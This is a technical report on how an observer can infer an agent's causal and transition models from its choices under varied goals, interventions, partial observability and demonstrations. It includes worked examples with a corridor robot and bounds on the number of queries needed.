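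The researchers could not check those beliefs directly, so they tested whether the beliefs were useful. A program worked out where a player's action would lead under the believed dynamics and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

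The improvement is indirect evidence that the method found something like the players' beliefs. But the assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which might help players whatever they believed. A comparison with a program that only slowed the lander down would have separated the two explanations. The results from simulated users are better evidence of accuracy because those users' beliefs were known, but their choices also closely followed the assumed model. For human players, an error in the noise formula could look like a false belief about the physics.

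## An agent tested in altered environments

An observer can also keep the goal fixed and change the environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent whose regret stays low under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which predicts the effects of altering part of the environment. As with the counting goal, the observer looks for the point at which the agent's choice flips, but finds it by mixing two changes in varying proportions instead of raising the threshold k.

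### One decision in a causal network

The environment is a *causal Bayesian network*. It consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects that never form a loop, and a table for each variable of its probabilities given each setting of its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and some of the variables. The observer knows the variables and the utility function, but not the arrows or the probabilities.

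An *intervention* changes how a variable gets its value. The observer may fix a variable at one value, or replace each of its values using a rule that ignores the other variables. Both kinds are well defined whichever way the arrows point. The observer can also mix two interventions, applying the first with probability q and the second otherwise. Richens and Everitt treat the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes an intervention and returns the agent's decision rule. A query is therefore one intervention and the decision that follows.

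The theorem needs two assumptions. No decision may be best for every setting of the variables, since the agent would then never have to adapt. The decision also must not influence any variable that affects the utility, so the robot in the corridor cannot press the button itself. Suppose instead that a timer presses right, and the robot bets on whether the press will work. It earns 1 if it bets correctly and 0 otherwise. The press works 35% of the time with a charged battery and 10% of the time with a low one, and the battery is charged 80% of the time. (The example and its figures are this report's own.)

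### Finding the flip and solving for the probabilities

The observer first fixes the battery at "charged". The robot bets that the press will fail, since failure has probability 0.65. The second intervention forces the press to work, so the robot should bet on success. When the observer mixes the two, the press works with probability

1 − 0.65q.

This equals one half at q = 0.769, where a perfect robot switches its bet. An observer who doesn't know p but has found this value, q*, can calculate p = 1 − 1/(2q*) = 0.35.

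The general formula has the same form. Let Δ₀ be the advantage of one decision over another under the second intervention, which the observer can work out from the utility function. Let Q be the same decision's advantage under the first intervention, which is unknown and negative. The two decisions tie when q*Q + (1 − q*)Δ₀ = 0, so

Q = Δ₀(1 − 1/q*).

For the robot, Δ₀ = 1 and Q = 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3.

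Fixing the battery at "low" moves the flip to q = 0.556, which gives a success probability of 0.10. Only the battery differs between the two tests, so there must be an arrow from the battery to the press. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) work through a similar case in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, where a flip at 5/7 gives a probability of 0.7 under one setting of a variable. The probability under the other setting is 0.1, and the difference reveals the arrow.

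Next, the observer lets the battery vary naturally. The flip is now at 0.714, so the press works 30% of the time overall. Since 0.30 is a weighted average of 0.35 and 0.10, the battery must be charged with probability (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.35 − 0.10) = 0.8.

The full procedure works backwards in this way from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, then to the causes of those. Richens and Everitt prove that, for a perfect agent, the procedure recovers every arrow and probability upstream of the utility, including those of variables the agent cannot see. The result holds for almost all networks. The exceptions are finely balanced networks, such as one where a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never affects the best decision.

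### The number of queries

Richens and Everitt locate the flip by drawing N random values of q between 0 and 1. They estimate q* as the share of draws for which the agent makes the decision that is best under the second intervention. Their proof lets N grow without limit and gives no finite number of queries.

For the robot, estimating p with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,270 draws. Binary search needs far fewer queries. After one query to learn the robot's bet in the unmixed case, ten more place p within a range of 0.0008 if the robot never errs. The 1,270 and 0.0008 figures were calculated for this report.

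Recovering a whole network can still take many queries, because the observer may have to test each variable under every setting of the others. With ten yes-or-no variables, this means up to 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 flips, or about 56,000 queries at eleven per flip (calculated here). The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, can reduce this number if some of the direct causes are known in advance.

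### How the error grows with regret

Richens and Everitt measure regret as a difference in expected utility, with utility scaled to run from 0 to 1. We write this regret as ρ to distinguish it from the relative regret δ.

At a mixing proportion q, the robot's two bets differ in value by |1 − 1.3q|. A deterministic robot can choose the worse one only if this difference is at most ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the flip can therefore lie anywhere from 0.731 to 0.808, and the estimate of p anywhere from 0.316 to 0.381 (calculated here). For small ρ, the general bound on the error in Q is

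ρ(1 − Q/Δ₀),

plus terms of order ρ². For the robot this is 0.065, or about 0.033 in p. A detailed walkthrough, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, derives the simpler bound ρ/q̃, where q̃ is the observed flip. The observer can calculate this one without knowing Q.

Theorem 2 of Richens and Everitt extends the result to the whole network. The error in every recovered probability is zero when ρ is zero and grows linearly while ρ is small. In the example, the error in the chance of success with a charged battery is about 0.65ρ, but the error in the chance that the battery is charged can reach 5.6ρ, or 0.28 at ρ = 0.05 (calculated here). The second error is larger because the calculation divides by the battery's effect on the chance of success, which is only 0.25, and this magnifies the errors from all three flips.

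Regret also makes weak causes harder to detect. Richens and Everitt add an arrow only if the error ranges for two settings of the possible cause do not overlap. This rule prevents false arrows but can miss real ones. For the robot, the ranges for a charged and a low battery begin to overlap at a ρ of about 0.16, even if both flips occur exactly where they should (calculated here).

The walkthrough identifies three further assumptions that the proof makes without stating them:

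- The imperfect agent is deterministic.
- Its regret is bounded for each thing it might observe, not just on average.
- Its choice flips at one clean point.

The third is harmless when there are only two decisions, because every answer is correct outside the range where the regret bound allows mistakes, so the share of draws still gives a value of q inside that range (argument made here). The second matters only for variables that affect utility solely through what the agent sees, because for the others the observer hides all the agent's observations.

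The first assumption matters more. A randomizing robot with ρ = 0.05 can bet wrongly some of the time at every q, and these errors add up. If the observer counts sampled bets, the estimate of p can settle anywhere from 0.19 to 0.43. If the observer instead searches for the point where the robot's *favoured* bet changes, the range narrows to between 0.28 and 0.41. With this search, randomizing has the same effect as doubling the regret (calculated here), as it does when counting goals.

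### Model error in simulated environments

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, X and Y. For each environment, they randomly chose the probabilities, the utilities, and whether X caused Y or Y caused X. The simulated agent chose at random between the two decisions if both were within its regret bound, and otherwise made the better one. The observer could estimate the whole model from four flips, one for each value at which it could fix X or Y.

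Their example is two diseases that doctors can cure but nobody can observe directly. An observer could cure one disease in a group of patients and watch how a doctor's use of pain relief changes.

The simulation measured regret as a fraction of the difference in value between the two decisions before any intervention. With a regret bound of 30%, the method still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The error in the recovered probabilities rose with regret, though apparently less than proportionally. In a few cases, sampling error led to impossible probabilities, which the researchers replaced with random guesses.

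These results are averages over random environments, so they do not contradict the steep slope in the battery example. They also cover only the smallest network that has a direction of causation to find.

### Finer mixtures or longer goals

With a counting goal of n attempts, even a perfect agent's answers leave p uncertain by about 1/n. A mixing proportion has no such limit. Ten mixing queries narrow p to a range 0.0008 wide, and a counting goal would need about 1,200 attempts to match that.

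For an imperfect agent, long goals narrow the range of p more than mixing does. Suppose the robot is deterministic, has a relative regret of δ = 0.1, and switches its choices exactly where a perfect robot would. With mixing, p could be anywhere between about 0.316 and 0.384, however finely the observer sets q. A counting goal with 100 attempts narrows this to between about 0.342 and 0.359 (both ranges calculated here). Adding attempts lets the same regret bound rule out more values of p, whereas finer mixing improves only the resolution.

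The observer could use both methods by having the timer press 100 times and applying the mixture independently to each press. The robot would bet on whether the count exceeds 35, and the observer would vary q until the robot changes its bet. The remaining error would be about 0.003 (derived here), but the robot's regret bound would have to cover bets on 100 presses.

Fine mixing also depends on the agent knowing the proportion. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the policy oracle receives the intervention directly, whereas real agents must detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that can handle unannounced changes could ignore the announcement, so it must have at least the same knowledge.

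That answers the objection to the theorem, but the practical difficulty remains. A robot that had to learn the mixture from experience would need about 2.7 million presses to tell a success rate of 0.4995 from one of 0.5005, with a 5% chance of error either way (calculated here). A single query would then take far more than observing one decision. If the observer only describes the change, the agent has to accept the description and act on it. Actually making the change requires control over every variable upstream of the utility, which is much harder than setting a goal.

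### Causal structure and transition probabilities

Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Their argument concerns variables that change at the same time step. Suppose that after each press the robot's motor is hot or cool and a warning lamp is on or off, with these probabilities:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
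| --- | --- | --- |
| Motor hot | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Motor cool | 0 | 0.6 |

The heat may switch on the lamp, or the lamp's circuit may heat the motor. Both wirings can produce this table, and the best policy for any goal depends only on the transition probabilities, so no set of goals can reveal which wiring the robot has.

An intervention can distinguish the two cases. If the observer forces the lamp off, the motor is still hot 40% of the time if heat is the cause, but only 14% of the time if the lamp is. A robot betting on the motor's temperature would bet on "cool" in both cases, but mixing in an intervention that makes the motor hot would flip its bet at q = 0.83 in the first case and 0.58 in the second (example calculated here).

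Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they give the effect of each action on the next state. For the corridor, these effects may be all the observer wants, and the observer can recover them using counting goals without changing the environment. The method of Richens and Everitt does not recover the effects of the agent's own actions, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the relevant variables. It also reveals nothing about variables that do not affect the task. Altered environments can reveal causal directions that goals cannot, but neither theorem's result includes the other's.

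Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect the environment. Their workshop version requires a perfect agent and assumes the observer already knows the probability tables of the variables the decision directly affects. If the robot pressed its own button, the probability p that the press moved it would be in one of those tables, so the observer would have to know p in advance or have a timer press the button while the robot bets.

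## An agent that cannot see the full state

The results on counting goals and two-run goals assume that the agent sees the state it is in. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent with only a partial view would have to learn about the hidden part of its environment. Two later papers reach different answers because they state goals differently. Cifuentes states goals in terms of hidden states and proves that an observer can still recover the hidden transition probabilities, even from an agent that sees nothing. Nayebi states goals in terms of what the agent will observe and finds that low regret does not determine those probabilities.

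A *partially observable* controlled Markov process adds a set of observations and, for every state, the probability of each observation. In one of Cifuentes's versions of the corridor, the robot's sensor reports either the correct position or, with a fixed probability, a failure. If it always fails, all five positions look the same to the robot. The robot's choices can depend only on its past readings and presses.

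States that look alike can trap an agent. Cifuentes gives an example with three states, the first two of which produce the same observation. To reach the third, the agent must press one button in the first state and the other button in the second. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same press never reaches the third state, but one that presses at random eventually reaches it with probability 1.

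### Why the bound does not change

Theorem 3 of Cifuentes states that the bound for randomizing agents whose action probabilities are visible holds unchanged when the agent has only observations. With δ = 0.1, p = 0.35 and 1,000 attempts, the error is at most 0.021 (calculated here), whether the sensor works always, sometimes or never.

The proof requires each branch's best success probability to stay the same when the agent sees less. Seeing less cannot raise it, because an agent with full sight could ignore the extra information. To show that it doesn't fall either, Cifuentes considers an agent that makes the required first move and then acts at random. In a finite communicating environment, random presses keep bringing the robot back to the middle, where it presses right half the time. It eventually makes all n attempts, and each succeeds with probability p whether or not the robot knows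 it is making one. Any particular order of successes and failures is therefore as likely as it is for an agent with full sight.

Cifuentes sums over everything the agent might observe. A random policy doesn't depend on the observations, so their probabilities add up to 1 and drop out.

The agent needs knowledge only for its opening move, and the best opening move still depends on p alone. The other results for counting goals and two-run goals use the same success probabilities, so they carry over, including the bound for deterministic agents with any regret below 1 (derived here). A deterministic agent can use a fixed sequence of presses instead of random ones. Random sequences achieve the best possible probability on average, and no sequence can exceed it, so almost every fixed sequence achieves it.

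However, the answers contain no information about the agent's sensor, because a robot with perfect sight and a blind one should make the same first move. The observer can therefore recover the environment's dynamics but not what the agent can see.

### Three reservations

Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and gives three reasons for caution. One is that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. In the earlier example, the goal was to reach either end of the corridor and be back in the middle at the next step. Suppose the robot arrives at the right end just as its sensor fails, presses right, and lands in the middle. It has achieved the goal without seeing that it had reached the end.

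The goals also have no deadline. If both buttons work 35% of the time, a robot that sees its position needs two presses per attempt on average, while one that presses at random needs six (calculated here). Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

A small calculation shows how a penalty could do so. Suppose every press carries a 5% risk of a breakdown that ends the task. After a successful attempt the robot is out of the middle, and it gets back before breaking down with probability 0.87. Series with many successes are therefore less likely to be completed. Even for a perfect robot that sees its position, the switch point on long goals settles at a fraction of the attempts equal to

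0.87p / (0.87p + 1 − p),

which is 0.32 when p = 0.35 (derived here). A robot that cannot see its position also has to work out how best to find its way back, and this depends on the rest of the corridor. Its opening move then reflects more than p.

The third reservation concerns goals stated in terms of observations. If every state gives the same observation, any such goal is either certain to be met or impossible, whatever the transition probabilities are. The best policy is then the same in every environment, so the observer learns nothing about the dynamics. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover when the agent's observations give only partial information about the state.

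A sensor that fails 20% of the time falls between these extremes. After a reading of "middle", pressing right leads to a reading of "one place right" with probability 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. An observer who uses goals about readings learns this 0.28, and can divide it by 0.8 to recover p = 0.35 if they know how the sensor fails. Otherwise, they cannot tell a poor motor from a poor sensor by this number alone (example calculated here).

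### Bets on future observations

Nayebi works with goals about observations from the start. A *test* consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success. For example, the robot might press right twice, and the test succeeds if the robot reads "right end" after the second press. After a history h of observations and actions, a test T succeeds with probability p_T(h). Its *margin* is the distance between p_T(h) and one half.

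The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, then carries out the prescribed actions. It announces its bet separately, so the bet itself doesn't affect the environment. The two bets have success probabilities that add up to 1, so the relation between regret and wrong choices is the same as for counting goals. If the average regret is δ̄ and a fraction f of the tests have a margin of at least γ, the average probability of a wrong bet on those tests is at most

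δ̄ / (f × c), with c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) as before.

With δ̄ = 0.05, γ = 0.25 and half of the tests above that margin, this is 0.15 (calculated here). Some tests must be likely to succeed and others likely to fail, because otherwise an agent could do well by always making the same bet.

Low regret also requires memory. Suppose a robot reads "left end" on one occasion and "right end" on another, and each time it then presses right and gets a failure reading. A test succeeds if the robot presses right again and reads one of the two left-hand positions. If the buttons work 35% of the time and the sensor fails 20% of the time, the test succeeds with probability 0.70 after the first history and 0 after the second. A robot that remembers only its latest reading can't distinguish the two histories, so it has to bet the same way after both, and its average regret is at least 0.29 (calculated here).

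Nayebi proves the general version, which concerns pairs of histories that end with the same observation but require opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. If the agent's memory merges such a pair, its probabilities of betting wrongly in the two cases add up to 1. When a randomly drawn pair and test meet these conditions with probability q, the average regret is at least qc/2. For γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, it is at least 0.10. An agent with regret below this bound must keep some of those histories distinct in its memory. The theorem does not cover histories that no test requires the agent to distinguish.

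### From bets to predictions

These bets show which outcome the agent expects, but not how strongly. Nayebi gives an environment in which the first observation is always the same. The later observations are all 0 with probability r or all 1 with probability 1 − r, depending on a hidden state fixed at the start. Each test has the same best bet for every r above one half, so even a perfect agent's bets cannot distinguish r = 0.6 from r = 0.9.

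A counting goal would normally solve this problem by making the agent repeat the attempt. Repetition is useless here because every later reading copies the first one after the start. Nayebi instead has the agent choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance of success λ. A perfect agent prefers the test when p_T(h) is above λ and the lottery when it is below. The observer offers K lotteries, with λ evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and takes the average probability with which the agent picks the test. If δ̄ is now the average regret on these choices, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

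2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With 20 lotteries, a perfect agent gives estimates within 0.025 of the true probability. If the agent's average regret is 0.005, the bound allows a typical (root-mean-square) error of up to 0.10. Both error figures are calculated here.

The error grows with the square root of the regret because a wrong choice loses little when λ is close to p_T(h). If the agent wrongly prefers the lottery for every λ less than e below the true probability, its average loss is about e²/2.

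Repeating this for many tests gives a table of predictions, but not yet a rule for updating them after a new observation. Nayebi shows how to recover such a rule when the predictions for d core tests determine all the others linearly. For each action and observation, a matrix then turns the old predictions into the new ones. The observer needs d suitably different histories, and at each one has to estimate the core tests and their one-step extensions. In total this takes

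d² × (1 + |A||O|) × K

queries, where |O| is the number of possible observations. In the corridor with the unreliable sensor, there are two buttons and six readings. If five core tests are enough, 20 lotteries per test lead to 6,500 queries (calculated here).

The theorem requires a very competent agent. Even if each of the five histories makes a different core test certain and the other four impossible, the agent's average regret must be below about 0.04% (calculated here) for the guarantee to apply. The limit is lower when histories lead to similar predictions.

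### Why the two results agree

Even a perfect table of predictions may not reveal the hidden transition probabilities. Suppose the robot sees only whether each press works, which depends on a battery it cannot see. In one environment, as in the earlier battery example, the battery is charged 80% of the time, and a press works with probability 0.35 when it is charged and 0.10 when it is low. In another, the battery is charged half the time, and the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.20. In both, the battery's state changes so rarely that it stays the same throughout a short test.

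In both environments, one press works with probability 0.30 and two in a row work with probability 0.10, so no test of one or two presses can tell the environments apart. Longer tests can tell them apart, because three presses in a row work with probability 0.0345 in the first environment and 0.0360 in the second (calculated for this report). If the sensor were completely dead, no test of any length could distinguish them.

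Nayebi explains that when an agent sees only an observation, its chance of success is a mixture over all the hidden states consistent with that observation. The 0.30 is such a mixture. Cifuentes's goals avoid the mixing because an attempt counts only if the robot is in the state under study. For example, a goal could count only presses made with a charged battery. These work 35% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other, so a competent robot would have to start differently in each. Nayebi therefore describes Cifuentes's theorem as a result about "fully observed goals".

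Both theorems are correct, but Cifuentes's assumption is much harder for a real agent to meet. Suppose a robot has learned about its environment only from separate trials of two presses. Its experience would look the same with either battery, so it would follow the same policy in both environments. It could not keep its regret much below one half in both on long enough counting goals about a charged battery, just as a robot that treats two values of p alike could not for both values. To do better, it would need another source of knowledge, such as a trainer who can see the battery and reward the robot accordingly. This is possible in a simulator, where the trainer has access to the full state.

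Nayebi's result is therefore the better guide to what an observer can expect to recover from an agent that has learned only from its own observations.

### Recreating a history

To recover one prediction, an observer needs many bets made after the same history. If the observer can run the agent's program, they can feed it the same record of observations each time. Otherwise, they have to make that history happen again. James and Singh worked on an early version of this setting in *Learning and Discovery of Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems with Reset*, learning models that describe a system through predictions about tests instead of hidden states.

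*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). It shows that any agent that is optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of how its observations evolve. The extension uses resets, which let an observer restart the environment, regenerate a history and probe the agent again. Like Nayebi, Goyal and Yadav recover the dynamics of observations, but they assume an optimal agent, while Nayebi allows some average regret.

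Waiting for an exact history to recur can take a very long time. Goyal and Yadav show that the observer can instead accept histories that lead to approximately the same *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. This adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples.

The first battery shows why the saving can be so large. Suppose the robot presses right 20 times after each restart, and the observer wants to question it after one particular order of six successes and 14 failures. That order comes up about once in 280,000 restarts. But the order doesn't affect the belief about the battery. Any history with six successes in 20 leads to the same belief, a 98.7% chance that the battery is charged, and such histories come up about once in seven restarts. If the observer also accepts histories with more than six successes, the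 chance that the battery is charged rises by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the predicted chance that the next press works changes by at most 0.003. More than half of restarts then qualify, so offering 20 lotteries would take about 33 restarts instead of 5.6 million (all calculated here).

In a simulator, the observer could avoid the wait by setting the hidden variables directly. Jiang (2025) explains in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* that these variables must be drawn from the belief state, which is often infeasible to do exactly. One method runs the simulator repeatedly and keeps only the runs that match the history. For exact sampling, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the history, even if only a few observations are possible.

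Approximate methods are faster, and Jiang studies how to choose among them. Under some conditions, the number of simulated histories needed to choose grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate methods. But a method chosen because it predicts observations well may still be unreliable if the observer sets the hidden variables once and lets the simulator run. Jiang gives guarantees for such a choice when the observer resets the hidden variables repeatedly during the run.

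## How few answers could suffice

The query counts so far are for particular methods, such as binary search or majority voting, and a better method might need fewer answers. Counting the possible sequences of answers gives a minimum number of answers that every method needs, whichever goals the observer sets.

If a goal has two branches, each answer is one of two opening actions, so m answers can come out in at most 2ᵐ ways. The observer turns each series of answers into one estimate and so has at most 2ᵐ estimates to choose from. Each estimate is within ε of the truth for a range of p no longer than 2ε. To cover every p from 0 to 1, the observer therefore needs

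m ≥ log₂(1/(2ε)).

For ε = 0.01, this means telling 50 ranges apart. Since log₂ 50 = 5.64, the observer needs at least six answers.

With a perfect agent, binary search reaches this limit. A counting goal with 50 attempts has 51 possible switch points, each of which confines p to a range no wider than 0.02. Binary search finds the right one in six queries. With 100 attempts and k*/n as the estimate of p, it takes seven (calculated here).

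Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) proved a general version in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*. Let N be the smallest number of estimates such that every possibility lies within ε of at least one of them. If the observer can ask any yes/no question, log₂ N questions, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient. Allowing mistakes reduces the number only slightly. An observer who only has to be right about p half the time needs five answers instead of six (calculated here).

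The limit of one bit per answer applies only to two-way choices. An agent with five possible first actions could convey up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per answer if the goal had five branches. No such limit applies to an observer who can read action probabilities, since a single probability from a softmax agent with known β determines p exactly.

### A whole environment

For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the observer has to find 100 lists of 20 probabilities, one for each pair of state and action. The probabilities in a list add up to 1, so 19 of them determine the 20th. Those 19 cannot add up to more than 1, so the possible lists fill a volume of only 1/19!, compared with 1 if each of the 19 could take any value from 0 to 1.

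An estimate that is within ε on every entry covers a volume of at most (2ε)¹⁹. For ε = 0.01, the number of estimates needed for one list is therefore at least

(1/19!) / 0.02¹⁹ = 50¹⁹/19! ≈ 1.57 × 10¹⁵,

and its logarithm is 19 × 5.644 − 56.76 = 50.48 bits. For all 100 lists, the observer needs about 5,050 bits, and so at least that many two-way answers (calculated here).

Running a separate binary search for each transition probability takes far more queries. With 100 attempts, each search has to distinguish 101 switch points, which takes log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. For 2,000 transition probabilities, this comes to about 13,300 queries, or at most 14,000 if we round up to 7 queries per search.

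Most of the excess comes from starting every search in the middle. Twenty probabilities that add up to 1 average 0.05, so asking first whether p is above one half usually gets a predictable answer. The observer needs fewer queries if it searches upwards in steps of two. With 50 attempts, it asks about k = 1, then 3, then 5, until the agent picks "at most k", and one more query determines which of the last two values is the switch point. For a perfect agent, this takes about 5,900 queries on average if every environment is equally likely, and never more than 7,500 (derived here). Ordinary counting goals therefore come within about 20% of the limit on average.

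If the observer could ask any yes/no question, about 7,200 questions would always be enough (calculated here from the result of Kulkarni and colleagues). The observer can round each list to multiples of 0.01 that still add up to 1, without moving any entry by as much as 0.01, and there are about 4.9 × 10²¹ such lists. Many of the questions would concern the whole table at once, and there may be no goal that makes an agent answer them.

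### Noisy answers

An answer that is sometimes wrong conveys less than one bit. If it is wrong with probability w, independently each time, it carries at most

1 + w log₂ w + (1 − w) log₂(1 − w)

bits. Information theorists call this the *capacity* of a noisy channel. For w = 0.3 it is 0.119 bits, so finding one probability to within 0.01 takes at least 5.64/0.119, or about 48 samples. The table gives the limits for other error rates (all calculated here).

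| Chance of a wrong answer | Bits per answer, at most | Samples for one probability | Samples for the 20-state environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 5,050 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 11 | 9,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 48 | 42,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 195 | 174,000 |
| 0.49 | 0.00029 | 19,600 | 17.5 million |

These figures count only the information needed to name an answer. Being confident in it costs extra. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved that the best possible search through N ordered positions, with failure chance η, takes on average about

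(1 − η) log₂ N / C + 2 log₂(1/η) / [(1 − 2w) log₂((1 − w)/w)]

noisy comparisons, where C is the capacity. They proved both that no method can do better and that some method does this well, up to a factor that approaches 1 as N grows. For 50 positions, w = 0.3 and η = 0.05, the two terms are 45 and 18, a total of 63. The older method of Burnashev and Zigangirov would take about 94 on average for the 51 switch points (both calculated here).

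The factor 1 − η in the first term reflects a trick that Gretta and Price describe. With probability almost η, the observer asks nothing and gives a wrong answer. Otherwise, the observer runs a search that almost never fails. This lowers the average number of samples without shortening any real search. Gretta and Price also proved that when there are enough positions, any method must use nearly the full number of samples in almost every successful run.

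An agent with bounded regret can do better than the row for w = 0.3, because Cifuentes's limit on the rate of wrong choices falls to about δ far from the switch point. With p = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, the robot may err at most 25% of the time at k = 36 out of 100, but at most 10.2% of the time at k = 3,600 out of 10,000, the same distance from p. At these error rates, its answer carries up to 0.19 bits in the first case and 0.53 bits in the second (calculated here).

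Fewer than 48 samples could suffice if the agent's regret is below 0.3 and its regret bound covers goals long enough to put most thresholds far from the switch point. For δ = 0.1 the minimum falls towards 11, but for δ = 0.4 it never falls below 195. These minimums don't apply to a deterministic agent, which needs only one sample per query.

### What one reward reveals

Counting goals are made to order, and few agents ever pursue one. Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair asked how much an observer could learn from an agent that simply maximizes a reward. They prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that its policy conveys exactly

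|S| × log₂|A|

bits about the environment. The observer starts with a *uniform prior*, which treats every possible table of transition probabilities as equally likely. The reward depends only on the state and differs between at least two states. The policy is optimal and deterministic, and looks only at the current state. The result holds for discounted rewards, for long-run average rewards and, with minor conditions, for rewards summed over a fixed number of steps.

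The proof shows that every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Given any two policies, we can swap the effects of their chosen actions in each state where they differ. The second policy then does in the new environment what the first did in the old one, so if the first was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it. The swap only rearranges the entries of the table, so it preserves volume, and repeating it restores the original environment. The two policies are therefore optimal in equal volumes of environments.

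The last step is to rule out ties. The difference in value between two policies is a *real analytic* function of the transition probabilities, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two policies, the proof constructs an environment where one earns more than the other, so the difference is not zero everywhere, and ties take up no volume.

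There are |A|^|S| policies, so learning which one is optimal leaves 1/|A|^|S| of the original volume. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 9.5 × 10¹³ policies, and learning the optimal one gives 46.4 bits.

The same figure holds for any prior that stays the same when the action labels are swapped. For other priors it is an upper limit. For example, an observer who already knows that "right" tends to move the robot right can predict much of the policy for reaching the right end, and so learns less from seeing it.

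### At least 109 rewards

One policy supplies less than 1% of the 5,050 bits needed for the 20-state environment. Even if policies for different rewards never repeated any information, the observer would need

5,048 / 46.44 = 108.7,

or at least 109 reward functions (derived here). Reading 109 policies in full means looking at an action 2,180 times, fewer than the 5,050 two-way answers only because each action is a choice among five.

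The real number is probably higher, because policies for similar rewards overlap. For example, doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it provides no new information.

With long-run average rewards, no number of answers is enough (this is the report's own argument). Suppose every button in the corridor becomes half as reliable, so that a 35% chance of moving becomes 17.5% and the robot otherwise stays where it is. Under any policy, the robot takes twice as long on average to make each move but spends the same share of its time in each position, so for every average reward, the best policy is the same in both corridors. A counting goal would distinguish them easily, because ten or fewer successes in 40 attempts is unlikely in the original corridor but likely in the altered one.

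As the slower corridor shows, an observer can never recover the whole table from long-run average rewards alone. This is relevant to a criticism of the theorem by Richens and colleagues. Harwood and colleagues find the theorem's goals unnatural, since the observer has to state them in temporal logic, and consider reward maximization the more standard way to describe an agent's purpose.

Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information about the environment a suboptimal policy contains. The answer must depend on the reward as well as the policy's regret (this report's own argument). If the rewards all lie between 0.990 and 0.999, every policy earns at least 99% of the best possible total. A policy with a regret of 0.01 then need not contain any information about the environment, whereas an optimal one still contains |S| log₂|A| bits.

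They also leave open whether the result holds for policies that randomize. In almost every environment the optimal policy is unique and deterministic, so an agent that randomizes is suboptimal, and this question is largely the same as the one about suboptimal agents. Agents with memory and agents that see only part of the state are also open cases.

### Learning from demonstrations

Often the observer cannot choose the goals and has only a record of an expert's behavior. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) use both the transitions that followed each action and the fact that the expert chose that action as evidence. They assume that the observer knows the reward.

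Their method sorts the actions in each visited state into those the expert took and those the expert never took. It then requires the recovered dynamics to explain this division. With Q(s, a) for the long-run value of action a in state s, and d for a margin that the observer sets, the constraints are

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≥ d if the expert took a but not b,

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)| ≤ d if the expert took both a and a′.

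Softmax methods, such as the one by Herman and colleagues, would also rank the actions the expert took by how often each occurs. Benac and colleagues avoid this because doctors often choose between similar treatments without ranking them, but firmly reject bad ones.

Many tables of probabilities satisfy the constraints. The basic version of the method, Inverse Transition Learning, picks one that stays close to the observed frequencies. Because the values Q depend on the unknown dynamics, the method works in rounds. Each round holds the long-run values fixed from the previous round, solves the simpler problem, and updates the values. The rounds repeat until the constraints hold.

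A Bayesian version produces many plausible tables instead of one. Its sampler moves through the space of tables and bounces off the boundaries that the constraints set, and it rejects 20% to 60% of its draws. Drawing tables at random and discarding those that break a constraint would reject nearly every draw.

The researchers tested both versions on a 25-state grid with four actions, where moves slipped 20% of the time, and on ten random environments with 15 states and five actions. They generated 100 sets of demonstrations for the grid and 50 for each random environment. The table gives average results for experts who had several near-optimal actions in about 40% of states. The percentages are the share of states in which the policy computed from the recovered dynamics takes a "good action", meaning a near-optimal one.

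| | Observed frequencies alone | Softmax method | Inverse Transition Learning | Bayesian version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid: good actions | 37% | 65% | 65% | 78% |
| Grid: good actions under a new reward | 39% | 50% | 51% | 64% |
| Grid: error in the dynamics | 141 | 138 | 137 | 159 |
| Random: good actions | 43% | 54% | 76% | 75% |
| Random: good actions under a new reward | 46% | 46% | 50% | 38% |
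| Random: error in the dynamics | 111 | 111 | 102 | 123 |

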